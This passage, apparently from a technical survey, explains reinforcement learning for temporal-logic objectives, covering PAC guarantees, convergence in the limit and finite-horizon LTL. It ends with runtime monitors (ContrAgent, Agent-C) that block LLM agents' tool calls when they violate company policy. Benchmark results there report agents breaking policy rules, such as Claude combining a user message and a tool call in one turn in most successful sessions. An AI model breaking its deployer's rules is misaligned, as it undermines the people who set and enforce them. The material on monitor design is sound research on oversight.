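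In Bozkurt and colleagues' scheme, once someone has fixed the two discount factors, an agent can learn a nearly optimal policy for the resulting rewards, with a guarantee. The difficulty with LTL is that no finite amount of experience can guarantee that the factors were close enough to 1 for that policy to be good for the formula.

Continuity is sufficient for a guarantee but not necessary. Yang and colleagues give an objective that assigns 0 to the single sequence

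$$abaabaaab\ldots,$$

in which the stretches of $a$ keep getting longer, and 1 to every other sequence. It is not continuous, because a run can follow this sequence for any number of steps and then leave it. They argue that every policy has value 1, since a finite Markov chain produces this exact sequence with probability 0. This overlooks policies with unlimited memory, which could write the sequence on purpose if the environment let them choose the letters. But the objective is still learnable without any samples, because every positional policy has value 1. The example is artificial, and Yang and colleagues know of no objective in the literature that resembles it.

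### Knowledge that restores a guarantee

The lower bound for the bay depends on $p$, so it helps an agent to know something about $p$ in advance. The most direct information is a lower limit on every non-zero transition probability. Pranav Ashok, Jan Křetínský and Maximilian Weininger published a method based on such a limit in 2019, and Amogh Palasamudram and colleagues build on it in *Reinforcement Learning for Reachability*. If every possible transition has probability at least $p$, the chance of missing one in $n$ tries is at most $(1-p)^n$. With a limit of 0.001, an agent that has tried an action 2,995 times without leaving some region has at most a 5% chance of having missed a given exit. Without the limit, it cannot draw such a conclusion from any number of tries.

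The limit also applies after the product construction, because a deterministic automaton adds no randomness and so leaves the smallest probability the same as in the environment. Voloshin and colleagues' algorithm for finding low-cost policies needs the same information, given as their number $b$.

Yang and colleagues classify Ashok and colleagues' method as a best-effort guarantee. Given a time budget, the method returns a policy and a bound on the policy's error, but the bound can be 1, which is uninformative. The user therefore learns how good the guarantee is only at the end of the run.

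Other algorithms rely on different information. Mateo Perez, Fabio Somenzi and Ashutosh Trivedi gave a PAC algorithm for omega-regular requirements that relies on a mixing time, roughly the time after which a run's starting point no longer matters. In 2024, Jakub Svoboda, Suguman Bansal and Krishnendu Chatterjee gave a PAC algorithm for reachability that relies on the expected conditional distance, the average number of steps to the target among runs that reach it.

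In the bay, all three kinds of information limit $p$, because the boat takes $1/p$ steps on average to leave. If the average is known to be at most 1,000 steps, then $p$ is at least 0.001, and the lower bound on the number of samples falls from 1.6 million to 1,609 (for 90% confidence). In other tasks, the three kinds of information can differ greatly. Suppose a boat has to pass 20 locks in a row, each of which opens with probability 1/2 and otherwise sends the boat back to the start. The smallest transition probability is 1/2, but the boat needs about 2 million attempts at a lock on average to get through. We can infer little about how long such a task takes from a limit on probabilities, while the distance measures it directly.

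Someone who wrote the simulator may know these numbers, but for a real harbour they would be estimates. If the true value lies outside the assumed limit, the guarantee no longer holds, and the agent's data may not show this.

### Learning without a date

An agent that never stops learning can do without such information. A learning algorithm *converges in the limit* if, with probability 1, the values of its successive policies $\pi_n$ approach the optimum:

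$$J(\pi_n) \to \max_\pi J(\pi).$$

In the bay, the boat is certain to leave eventually, and from then on the agent knows which action is better, but it can't predict when the boat will leave.

Le and colleagues proved in 2024 that convergence in the limit is possible for all omega-regular requirements, answering a question Alur and colleagues had left open. Their algorithm translates the requirement into average reward, then approximately solves a sequence of discounted problems whose discount factors approach 1. In any finite environment, some factor below 1 is large enough that the best discounted policies are also best for average reward. A designer can't choose that factor in advance, but an algorithm that keeps raising its discount factor toward 1 eventually passes it.

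Suppose an algorithm must choose between a gamble that finishes at once with probability 0.9 and otherwise never finishes, and an option that is certain to finish eventually, with a chance of 0.05 per step. It prefers the certain option only if the discount factor exceeds 0.9942. If the discount factor starts at 0.5 and each round halves its distance to 1, it passes this threshold in round 8. If the chance per step is 0.005, the threshold is higher and is passed in round 11. Until then the algorithm recommends the gamble, and the user has no way of knowing which round is the right one.

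Palasamudram and colleagues criticise this dependence on discount factors, which have no direct connection to the environment and so give no insight into when optimal policies appear. They also note that Le and colleagues did not implement the method.

Rupak Majumdar, Mahmoud Salamati and Sadegh Soudjani gave a regret-free algorithm for temporal logic in 2025. Regret is the total shortfall of the policies used so far compared with the best one, and an algorithm is regret-free if the average shortfall tends to 0. Palasamudram and colleagues call this significantly weaker than convergence, because it allows infinitely many bad policies. For example, an agent that uses a useless policy in episodes 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, and the best policy otherwise, uses the useless one 100 times in 10,000 episodes. Its average shortfall tends to 0, but it never stops using the useless policy. However, regret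 bounds usually come with a rate, which plain convergence does not provide.

### Halving the guesses

Palasamudram and colleagues start from the methods that need the smallest transition probability, and guess it. In stage $k$ their algorithm sets the assumed smallest probability, the tolerance and the failure probability all to the same value:

$$p_k = \varepsilon_k = \delta_k = \frac{1}{2^k}.$$

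It then simulates the environment many times, builds a model from the counts and computes a policy.

The model is deliberately cautious. If an action led to some state in a fraction $\hat f$ of $n$ tries, the algorithm uses $\hat f - c$ as the probability (or 0 if this is negative), where

$$c = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta_P)}{2n}}$$

and $\delta_P$ is the permitted chance of error for that transition. Suppose the toy boat has got through the channel in 80 of 100 tries. With $\delta_P = 0.05$, the algorithm uses 0.66 for getting through and 0.06 for drifting back. The remaining 0.27 or so counts as failure when it computes a lower bound on the probability of success, and as success when it computes an upper bound. With more tries the two bounds approach each other. The algorithm also merges each region in which the agent could stay forever into a single state, because otherwise the upper bound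 there could remain at 1.

At some stage $p_k$ falls below the true smallest probability, and from then on each stage has a valid PAC guarantee. Eventually $\varepsilon_k$ also falls below the gap between the best deterministic positional policy and the next best, so a policy within $\varepsilon_k$ of the optimum must be optimal. Stage $k$ can still fail with probability $1/2^k$, but these probabilities have a finite sum, so by the Borel–Cantelli lemma only finitely many stages fail, with probability 1. From some stage on, the algorithm therefore outputs only optimal policies, whereas Le and colleagues prove only that the policies' values approach the optimum.

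Even someone who knew the environment's parameters could not predict this stage exactly, because the last failure is random, so the paper's suggestion that they could is slightly too strong. If both conditions hold from stage $K$ on, the chance of any failure from then on is at most $2^{1-K}$.

For the toy race and the task "eventually cross the line", the smallest probability is 0.2 and the gap between the policies is 1, so both conditions hold from stage 3. Palasamudram and colleagues also prove a general lower bound on the gap,

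$$(2D)^{-2|A||S|}\,2^{-2|S|},$$

where $D$ is a common denominator of the probabilities. With three states, four actions and $D = 5$, this is about $1.6 \times 10^{-26}$, which would put the change at stage 86. The sample sizes in the proof are just as pessimistic. At stage 3 of the toy race, its formula requires more than $5 \times 10^{15}$ samples of each relevant transition.

The algorithm did much better in practice. Palasamudram and colleagues ran an implementation with some practical adjustments ten times on each of nine standard verification benchmarks, with a limit of 36 hours per run. The policies reached their final success rate at a median of stage 2. At that stage the algorithm still tolerates an error of 0.25, so the guarantee alone doesn't explain why the policies were so good. On one benchmark, the dining philosophers, the upper and lower bounds began to converge only around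 stage 16. For 14 stages, then, the algorithm had an optimal policy but could not show that it was optimal.

The theorem covers reachability with a known target. For a general omega-regular requirement, the target consists of the accepting end components, which the agent would also have to learn.

### Q-learning without a discount

Building a model takes memory because the agent has to keep a count for every transition it has seen. *Q-Learning for Reachability in MEC-Free MDPs* (Chang and Bansal, 2026) presents Quasar, which converges in the limit without a model. Quasar is Q-learning with no discount factor and with values fixed at 1 for targets and 0 for dead ends. Chang and Bansal describe the method of Palasamudram and colleagues, who include Bansal, as a reduction to average reward. However, Palasamudram and colleagues state that their algorithm involves no conversion to rewards, and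 its steps confirm this.

Undiscounted Q-learning can get stuck on a false estimate if the agent can wait forever. Chang and Bansal therefore assume that there is no end component outside the targets and dead ends, so every policy must eventually reach one or the other. Let $T_s$ be the longest average time this can take from state $s$, over all policies. One step uses up one unit of this time, so the average of $T_{s'}$ over the next states (0 for targets and dead ends) is at most $T_s - 1$. If the error in each state is measured relative to $T_s$, an exact update multiplies the largest error by at most

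$$\beta = 1 - \frac{1}{\max_s T_s}.$$

This number serves the same purpose as the discount factor in ordinary Q-learning, but the environment determines it and the agent doesn't need to know it. Sampling errors average out over time if the learning rates decrease suitably.

The toy race violates the assumption because the boat can circle in the lagoon forever. If we remove circling, the boat takes at most 2.5 steps on average to cross the line, and $\beta$ is 0.6. In general, one can merge each end component into a single state, as Palasamudram and colleagues do, but this requires knowing which transitions are possible.

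The bay satisfies the assumption because both actions eventually take the boat out. Quasar therefore converges there with probability 1, although no PAC guarantee is possible. When $p$ is one in a million, $\beta$ is 0.999999.

Chang and Bansal tested two versions on the same nine benchmarks, after merging end components in three of them. The basic version updates its estimates during an episode. The version with *backward replay* waits until the episode ends and then makes the updates in reverse order, so a target's value can reach the start in one pass. For seven of the benchmarks, the table gives the median number of samples after which the estimated probability of success from the start stayed within 0.01 of the true value.

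| Benchmark | States | Best probability | Quasar, backward replay | Quasar, basic | Palasamudram and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ij.3 | 7 | 1 | 5 | 147 | 28 million |
| rabin.3 | 27,766 | 1 | 7 | 3.2 million | 930 million |
| ij.10 | 1,023 | 1 | 68 | not reached | not reached |
| firewire | 623 | 1 | 215 | not reached | not reached |
| pacman | 498 | 0.551 | 10,000 | 15 million | not reached |
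| zeroconf | 670 | 0.00002 | 1 | 1 | not reached |
| csma | 1,038 | 0.5 | 10 million | not reached | not reached |

Quasar's smallest sample counts are weak evidence that it learns quickly. The first time an action is used, Quasar replaces that action's estimate with the value of the next state, so with backward replay, a first episode that reaches the target sets the start state's estimate to 1, whatever the true probability is. The true value is 1 on six of the nine benchmarks, and on zeroconf it is almost 0, which is where the estimates begin. Pacman and csma are better tests because their true values lie between 0 and 1, and Quasar needed 10,000 and 10 million samples on them, respectively.

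The comparison also covers only value estimates, not the quality of the policies. The older method's estimate is the midpoint between its two bounds, which converge slowly because they have to be valid. The method's own paper reports that its policies were usually optimal from stage 2.

Quasar provides no bounds, so its user needs another way to decide when to stop. The published algorithm stops when an episode changes no estimate by more than a small threshold. All estimates start at 0, so if the first episode ends in a dead end, no estimate changes and the algorithm stops after that episode. In the bay, this would happen half the time if the agent chose its first actions at random. In their experiments, Chang and Bansal instead decided when to stop by comparing the estimates with true values computed beforehand from the full model.

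## Replacing "eventually" with a deadline: finite runs and language-model agents

An agent can learn to satisfy "cross the line within 100 steps" with a PAC guarantee, but there is no such guarantee for "eventually cross the line". A designer who needs the guarantee can therefore replace "eventually" with a deadline. In practice the requirement often has a deadline anyway, because every training episode and every session with a language-model agent ends at some point.

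### When the run has a last step

LTL$_f$ uses the same operators as LTL but applies them to finite runs, which have a last step. $\mathsf{F}\,\textit{line}$ means that the boat crosses the line before the run ends, and $\mathsf{G}\,\textit{afloat}$ means that it stays afloat through the last step. $\mathsf{X}\varphi$ is false at the last step because there is no next step.

Formulas for recurring events change meaning more. At the last step, $\mathsf{GF}\,\textit{line}$ can hold only if the boat is on the line at that moment. That final crossing also satisfies the formula at every earlier step, so $\mathsf{GF}\,\textit{line}$ means "the boat is on the line when the run ends", and so does $\mathsf{FG}\,\textit{line}$. A boat that crosses a hundred times but ends in the channel violates both formulas, and a single crossing at the last step is enough to satisfy them. A designer who wants repeated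 crossings has to specify how many, or the maximum number of steps between them.

In return, the translation into reward becomes very simple. Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli (2026), in *Learning Rational Strategies for Temporal Objectives in Multi-Agent Systems*, turn each agent's formula into a deterministic finite automaton and run it beside the environment. When the run ends, the agent earns 1 if the automaton is in an accepting state and 0 otherwise. The average of a quantity that is 1 on success and 0 on failure is the probability of success, so for every policy $\pi$

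$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[\text{final reward}] = \Pr\nolimits_\pi(\varphi).$$

This holds for all transition probabilities and needs no parameter such as $\zeta$. It doesn't conflict with the impossibility theorem of Alur and colleagues, which concerns discounted rewards on infinite runs. Adalat and colleagues point out that existing tools build the automata for typical formulas in milliseconds, despite the doubly exponential worst case.

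The agent also needs to keep track of time. Suppose a boat can keep trying a safe route, which has a 0.05 chance of finishing at each step, or take a gamble that finishes at once with probability 0.9 and otherwise sinks it. In a run of 10 steps, its best plan is to try the safe route for the first nine and gamble on the tenth if it still hasn't finished. This plan succeeds with probability 0.94. A policy that depends only on the boat's position cannot follow it, so the product has to include the number of steps taken so far.

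Discounting does no harm if all runs have the same length $H$, because it multiplies every policy's value by $\gamma^H$. If a run stops as soon as the boat finishes or sinks, at some step $T \le H$, earlier success is worth more, but within known limits:

$$\gamma^H \Pr\nolimits_\pi(\varphi) \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_\pi\big[\gamma^T \mathbf{1}_\varphi\big] \;\le\; \Pr\nolimits_\pi(\varphi),$$

where $\mathbf{1}_\varphi$ is 1 if the run satisfies $\varphi$ and 0 otherwise. To keep the error below $\xi$, a discount factor of $(1-\xi)^{1/H}$ is enough. For 1,000 steps and an error of 0.01, this is about 0.99999. Unlike the thresholds in earlier sections, the designer can compute it in advance. An ordinary discount factor of 0.99 gives almost no guarantee for runs of this length, since $0.99^{1000}$ is about 0.00004.

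A deadline also makes testing easier. Each completed run either satisfies the formula or doesn't, so the fraction of runs that succeed estimates the probability of satisfying it. With 1,000 independent runs, the margin of error is 0.043 at 95% confidence.

Adalat and colleagues use all this to train several agents with different goals. They look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of policies in which no agent can gain by changing only its own. A game with a last step always has an equilibrium, and one can construct it by working backwards from that step. They describe it as an open question whether even approximate equilibria exist in endless games where several players each try to reach a target.

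In experiments on eight small games, they report the agent and learning algorithm that did best in each, with success probabilities from 0.50 to 1.00. In a game about harvesting apples, the chosen agent had to collect an apple without another player zapping it, with probability at least 0.8. It reached 0.817, but given the margin of error, this doesn't establish that it met the requirement. Nash-Q, the algorithm for which they prove convergence, completed training only on a simple matrix game and reached the 96-hour limit on the others.

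A single reward at the end of a long run also gives a learner little information. Adalat and Belardinelli addressed this by giving graded rewards along the way. The newer method keeps the yes-or-no reward, but replays recorded stretches of experience as if the automaton had started in a different state and recomputes the final reward. If the coffee robot walks to the office without coffee, the method can reuse the same steps as an example of what would have happened if it had already collected the coffee.

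### Slow but certain

A fixed deadline can turn the best policy into the worst. Now suppose the boat must choose at the start between the gamble, which succeeds with probability 0.9, and a slow route that is certain to finish eventually. The table shows how the slow route does under different deadlines.

| Chance of finishing per step | Success within 100 steps | Success within 1,000 steps | Shortest deadline at which it beats the gamble |
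|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.994 | almost 1 | 45 |
| 0.005 | 0.394 | 0.993 | 460 |
| 0.0005 | 0.049 | 0.394 | 4,605 |

With a deadline of 100 steps and a chance of 0.005 per step, the agent gambles and fails one time in ten, although the slow route never fails if given enough time. The right deadline depends on a probability that the designer may not know. But the designer can at least base a deadline on facts about the task, such as how long a race lasts or how far a battery will carry a robot, whereas there is no basis outside the training program for choosing $\zeta$.

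Longer deadlines require more memory and more samples. Yang (2025), in *On the Learnability of General Reinforcement-learning Objectives*, notes that expressing "$a$ holds for 100 steps" in plain LTL takes a conjunction of 100 terms. Languages with time bounds, such as bounded LTL, shorten the formula, but an automaton still has to count the steps.

### A random deadline

Geometric LTL, from the 2017 paper on GLTL, leaves the run infinite and lets chance set the deadline. Yang defines it by translating it into ordinary LTL with an extra proposition $e$, which means "the operator expires now" and is true at each step with probability $\theta$:

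$$\mathsf{F}_\theta\,\varphi \;\mapsto\; \neg e\;\mathsf{U}\;\varphi, \qquad \mathsf{G}_\theta\,\varphi \;\mapsto\; \varphi\;\mathsf{U}\;(\varphi \wedge e).$$

"Eventually" succeeds if $\varphi$ happens before the operator expires, and "always" succeeds if $\varphi$ holds until it expires. The value of a run is the probability of success over the random expiry times. If the boat first crosses the line at step $T$, $\mathsf{F}_\theta\,\textit{line}$ has value $(1-\theta)^T$. If the boat first sinks at step $T$, $\mathsf{G}_\theta\,\textit{afloat}$ has value $1-(1-\theta)^T$.

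This approach gives a PAC guarantee for every formula, and a late finish loses a little value with each step instead of all of it at once. However, $(1-\theta)^T$ equals the discounted value of a reward of 1 for finishing at step $T$, with $\gamma = 1-\theta$. The agent may therefore again prefer a quick gamble to a certain but late finish, or a small risk of sinking at every step to a larger risk taken once.

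Nested operators can behave more strangely, because each has its own expiry events. For "$b$ infinitely often" with $\theta = 0.01$ for both operators, a run in which $b$ holds at every second step forever has a value of about 0.66, because "eventually" may expire between one $b$ and the next before "always" does. A run in which $b$ holds for the first 1,000 steps and never again has a value of 0.99996. Ordinary LTL accepts the first run and rejects the second.

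### A deadline without a number

Orna Kupferman, Nir Piterman and Moshe Vardi introduced prompt LTL in 2007. It adds an operator $\mathsf{F}_p$, "promptly", which requires some bound $k$ on the waiting time without specifying its value. The same $k$ must work at every point where the formula applies the operator.

For the patrol robot, $\mathsf{G}\,\mathsf{F}_p\,\textit{charger}$ rules out the policy that makes deliveries for longer and longer stretches between charges. That policy recharges infinitely often, but the gaps between charges eventually exceed any fixed $k$. The robot can still choose any $k$, and a larger $k$ always allows a higher average reward, so no policy is best.

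Leaving $k$ open also makes learning no easier. A boat that reaches the line does so after finitely many steps, so "promptly reach the line" is true of exactly the same runs as "eventually reach the line", and the proof that no PAC guarantee exists still applies.

Prompt LTL can also reject a sensible policy when delays are random. If the charger is behind the door that opens only half the time, the robot still recharges infinitely often with probability 1. But for any given $k$, some wait over infinitely many trips will almost surely exceed $k$, so the robot satisfies the prompt requirement with probability 0. A designer who knows the longest acceptable wait does better to specify it directly.

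### What a monitor can tell before the session ends

Language-model agents act on the world through tool calls, such as looking up an order or issuing a refund. A session ends when the model gives a final answer, the user leaves, or the program reaches a limit on steps or text. LTL$_f$ fits these finite sessions well, and Dantas and colleagues use it in their survey. They define a plan as a finite sequence of actions and call any temporal formula about a plan a "safety property". By this definition, "eventually send the refund" is a safety property, although Alpern and Schneider would call it a liveness property.

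The older distinction matters for a runtime monitor, a program that checks each tool call when the agent proposes it. Suppose one rule forbids refunds above $42, and another requires a confirmation after every refund:

$$\mathsf{G}(\textit{refund} \rightarrow \mathsf{F}\,\textit{confirm}).$$

A $50 refund breaks the first rule as soon as the agent proposes it, and the monitor can block it, much as a shield does. If the agent issues a permitted refund and then makes ten other calls, it hasn't yet broken the second rule, because the eleventh call may be the confirmation, so the monitor can report a violation only when the session ends.

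Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo (2026), in *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts*, build this difference into their monitor, ContrAgent. At each step, a rule is permanently satisfied, permanently violated, satisfied for now, or violated for now. The confirmation rule is "violated for now" after a refund. ContrAgent blocks a call only if it would make a violation permanent. Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo prove, for safety rules only, that checking during the session finds the same violations as checking the finished record. "Eventually" rules need an additional check at the end.

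A deadline lets the monitor intervene earlier. ContrAgent also accepts rules of the form $\mathsf{G}(\textit{refund} \rightarrow \mathsf{X}\,\textit{confirm})$, which require the agent's next action after a refund to be the confirmation. After a refund, the monitor therefore rejects any other call. It still can't make the agent send the confirmation, and if the agent stops instead, the rule is violated.

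### Obligations still open at the end

*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents Agent-C, a system with five basic kinds of rule. *Forall* restricts every call of a tool, and *Before* requires an earlier call, such as logging the user in before showing an order. The other three require something to happen. *Exists* requires a certain call at some point, *Seq* requires two calls in a given order, and *After* requires a later call, such as closing every file the agent opens.

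Whenever the model proposes a call, Agent-C uses a solver to check whether any continuation of the session could still satisfy all the rules. If none could, it rejects the call and has the model generate another. Opening a file always passes this test, since the agent can close it later. When the model gives its final answer, Agent-C checks again, assuming no more calls will follow. It records a safe end if every rule holds and an error end if, for example, a file is still open. The compliance theorem covers only sessions with a safe end, so Agent-C guarantees that it will detect an open file but not that the agent will close it. ContrAgent instead prompts the agent at the end to take any specific actions that are still missing, and the rule fails if the agent doesn't take them.

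The two systems also differ in how they combine rules. Suppose the agent must close every file it opens and cannot close files after logging out. Agent-C checks all rules together, so it should reject a logout while a file is open, because the agent could no longer satisfy both rules. ContrAgent checks each rule separately during the session. After logging out, the agent could still satisfy either rule on its own, so ContrAgent would allow the logout and detect the failure only at the end.

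Other systems leave out such obligations entirely. According to Xiao and colleagues, the 2026 system FORGE can require that something happened earlier but not that something happens later.

A small difference in a formula can add an obligation by accident. "No refund before a policy check" looks like $\neg\textit{refund}\;\mathsf{U}\;\textit{check}$, but "until" also requires the check to happen, even in a session where nobody asks for a refund. Xiao and colleagues therefore add "or never a refund":

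$$(\neg\textit{refund}\;\mathsf{U}\;\textit{check}) \vee \mathsf{G}\,\neg\textit{refund}.$$

This is a pure safety rule, as are the other three rules they use to show that a monitor with memory can catch violations that a check of single calls cannot. Both systems can express liveness, but neither paper gives separate results for rules that require a later action. The experiments mainly show how well the systems enforce "never" and "not before" rules.

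### Keeping the rules without finishing the task

Kamath and colleagues tested Agent-C on τ-bench, which has 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks. In each task, a language model plays a customer and the agent has to follow a written company policy. The table gives the percentage of tasks in which the agent followed the rules, and the percentage in which it also completed the task correctly.

| Tasks | Agent | Followed the rules, without → with Agent-C | Also completed the task, without → with Agent-C |
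|---|---|---|---|
| Retail | Qwen3-32B | 37.7 → 100 | 25.5 → 53.3 |
| Retail | GPT-5 | 91.9 → 100 | 71.0 → 73.6 |
| Airline | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 70.0 → 100 | 42.0 → 43.5 |
| Airline | GPT-5 | 71.3 → 100 | 38.0 → 42.8 |

Agent-C helped the weaker model most, partly because the model has to replace a rejected call with one that follows the rules. But GPT-5 still failed 57% of the airline tasks while following every rule. These failures include wrong actions as well as sessions that ended too early, so the failure rate doesn't measure how often the agent failed to stop or gave up.

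Xiao and colleagues tested ContrAgent on SOPBench, which separates tasks company policy permits from tasks it forbids. They used 40 tasks in each of seven areas, such as banking and healthcare, with Gemini 2.5 Flash as the agent.

| Safeguard | Permitted tasks completed (%) | Forbidden tasks correctly blocked (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 91 | 32 |
| Policy in the prompt | 64 | 94 |
| Second language model judges each call | 24 | 98 |
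| ContrAgent | 90 | 98 |

An agent that never called a tool would score 100% in the last column and 0% in the other. The judging model came fairly close to this, because it also blocked many calls that the policy allowed. In healthcare, ContrAgent lowered the completion rate from 90% to 83%. After a rejected call, the agent could have tried again but didn't. The monitor worked as intended, but the task remained unfinished because nothing required the agent to continue.

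ContrAgent can also grade recorded sessions. On τ²-bench, a similar customer-service test, Xiao and colleagues checked 4,464 sessions against 37 rules. Claude 3.7 completed between 25% and 60% of tasks in all four attempts, depending on the area, but it completed no task four times without breaking a rule. Most of this gap comes from one rule, which forbids writing to the user and calling a tool in the same turn. Claude broke it in 97–99% of its successful sessions. Excluding that rule, it completed 59%, 26% and 19% of tasks in the three areas four times without a violation. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, so the rates for agents without safeguards may not hold for newer ones.

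A more ambitious approach is to check the whole plan before the agent starts. This could reveal a missing confirmation before the refund goes out, but it requires a complete plan, and most deployed agents choose each action after seeing the result of the last one. Dantas and colleagues reviewed 38 studies and report that existing verified systems handle plans of 5 to 30 actions. Runtime monitors work for agents that plan as they go, but the reviewers find that the monitors' guarantees cover only single steps or short sequences. They also give seven of the field's nine main empirical claims the lowest certainty rating, because each rests on one or two studies in narrow settings.
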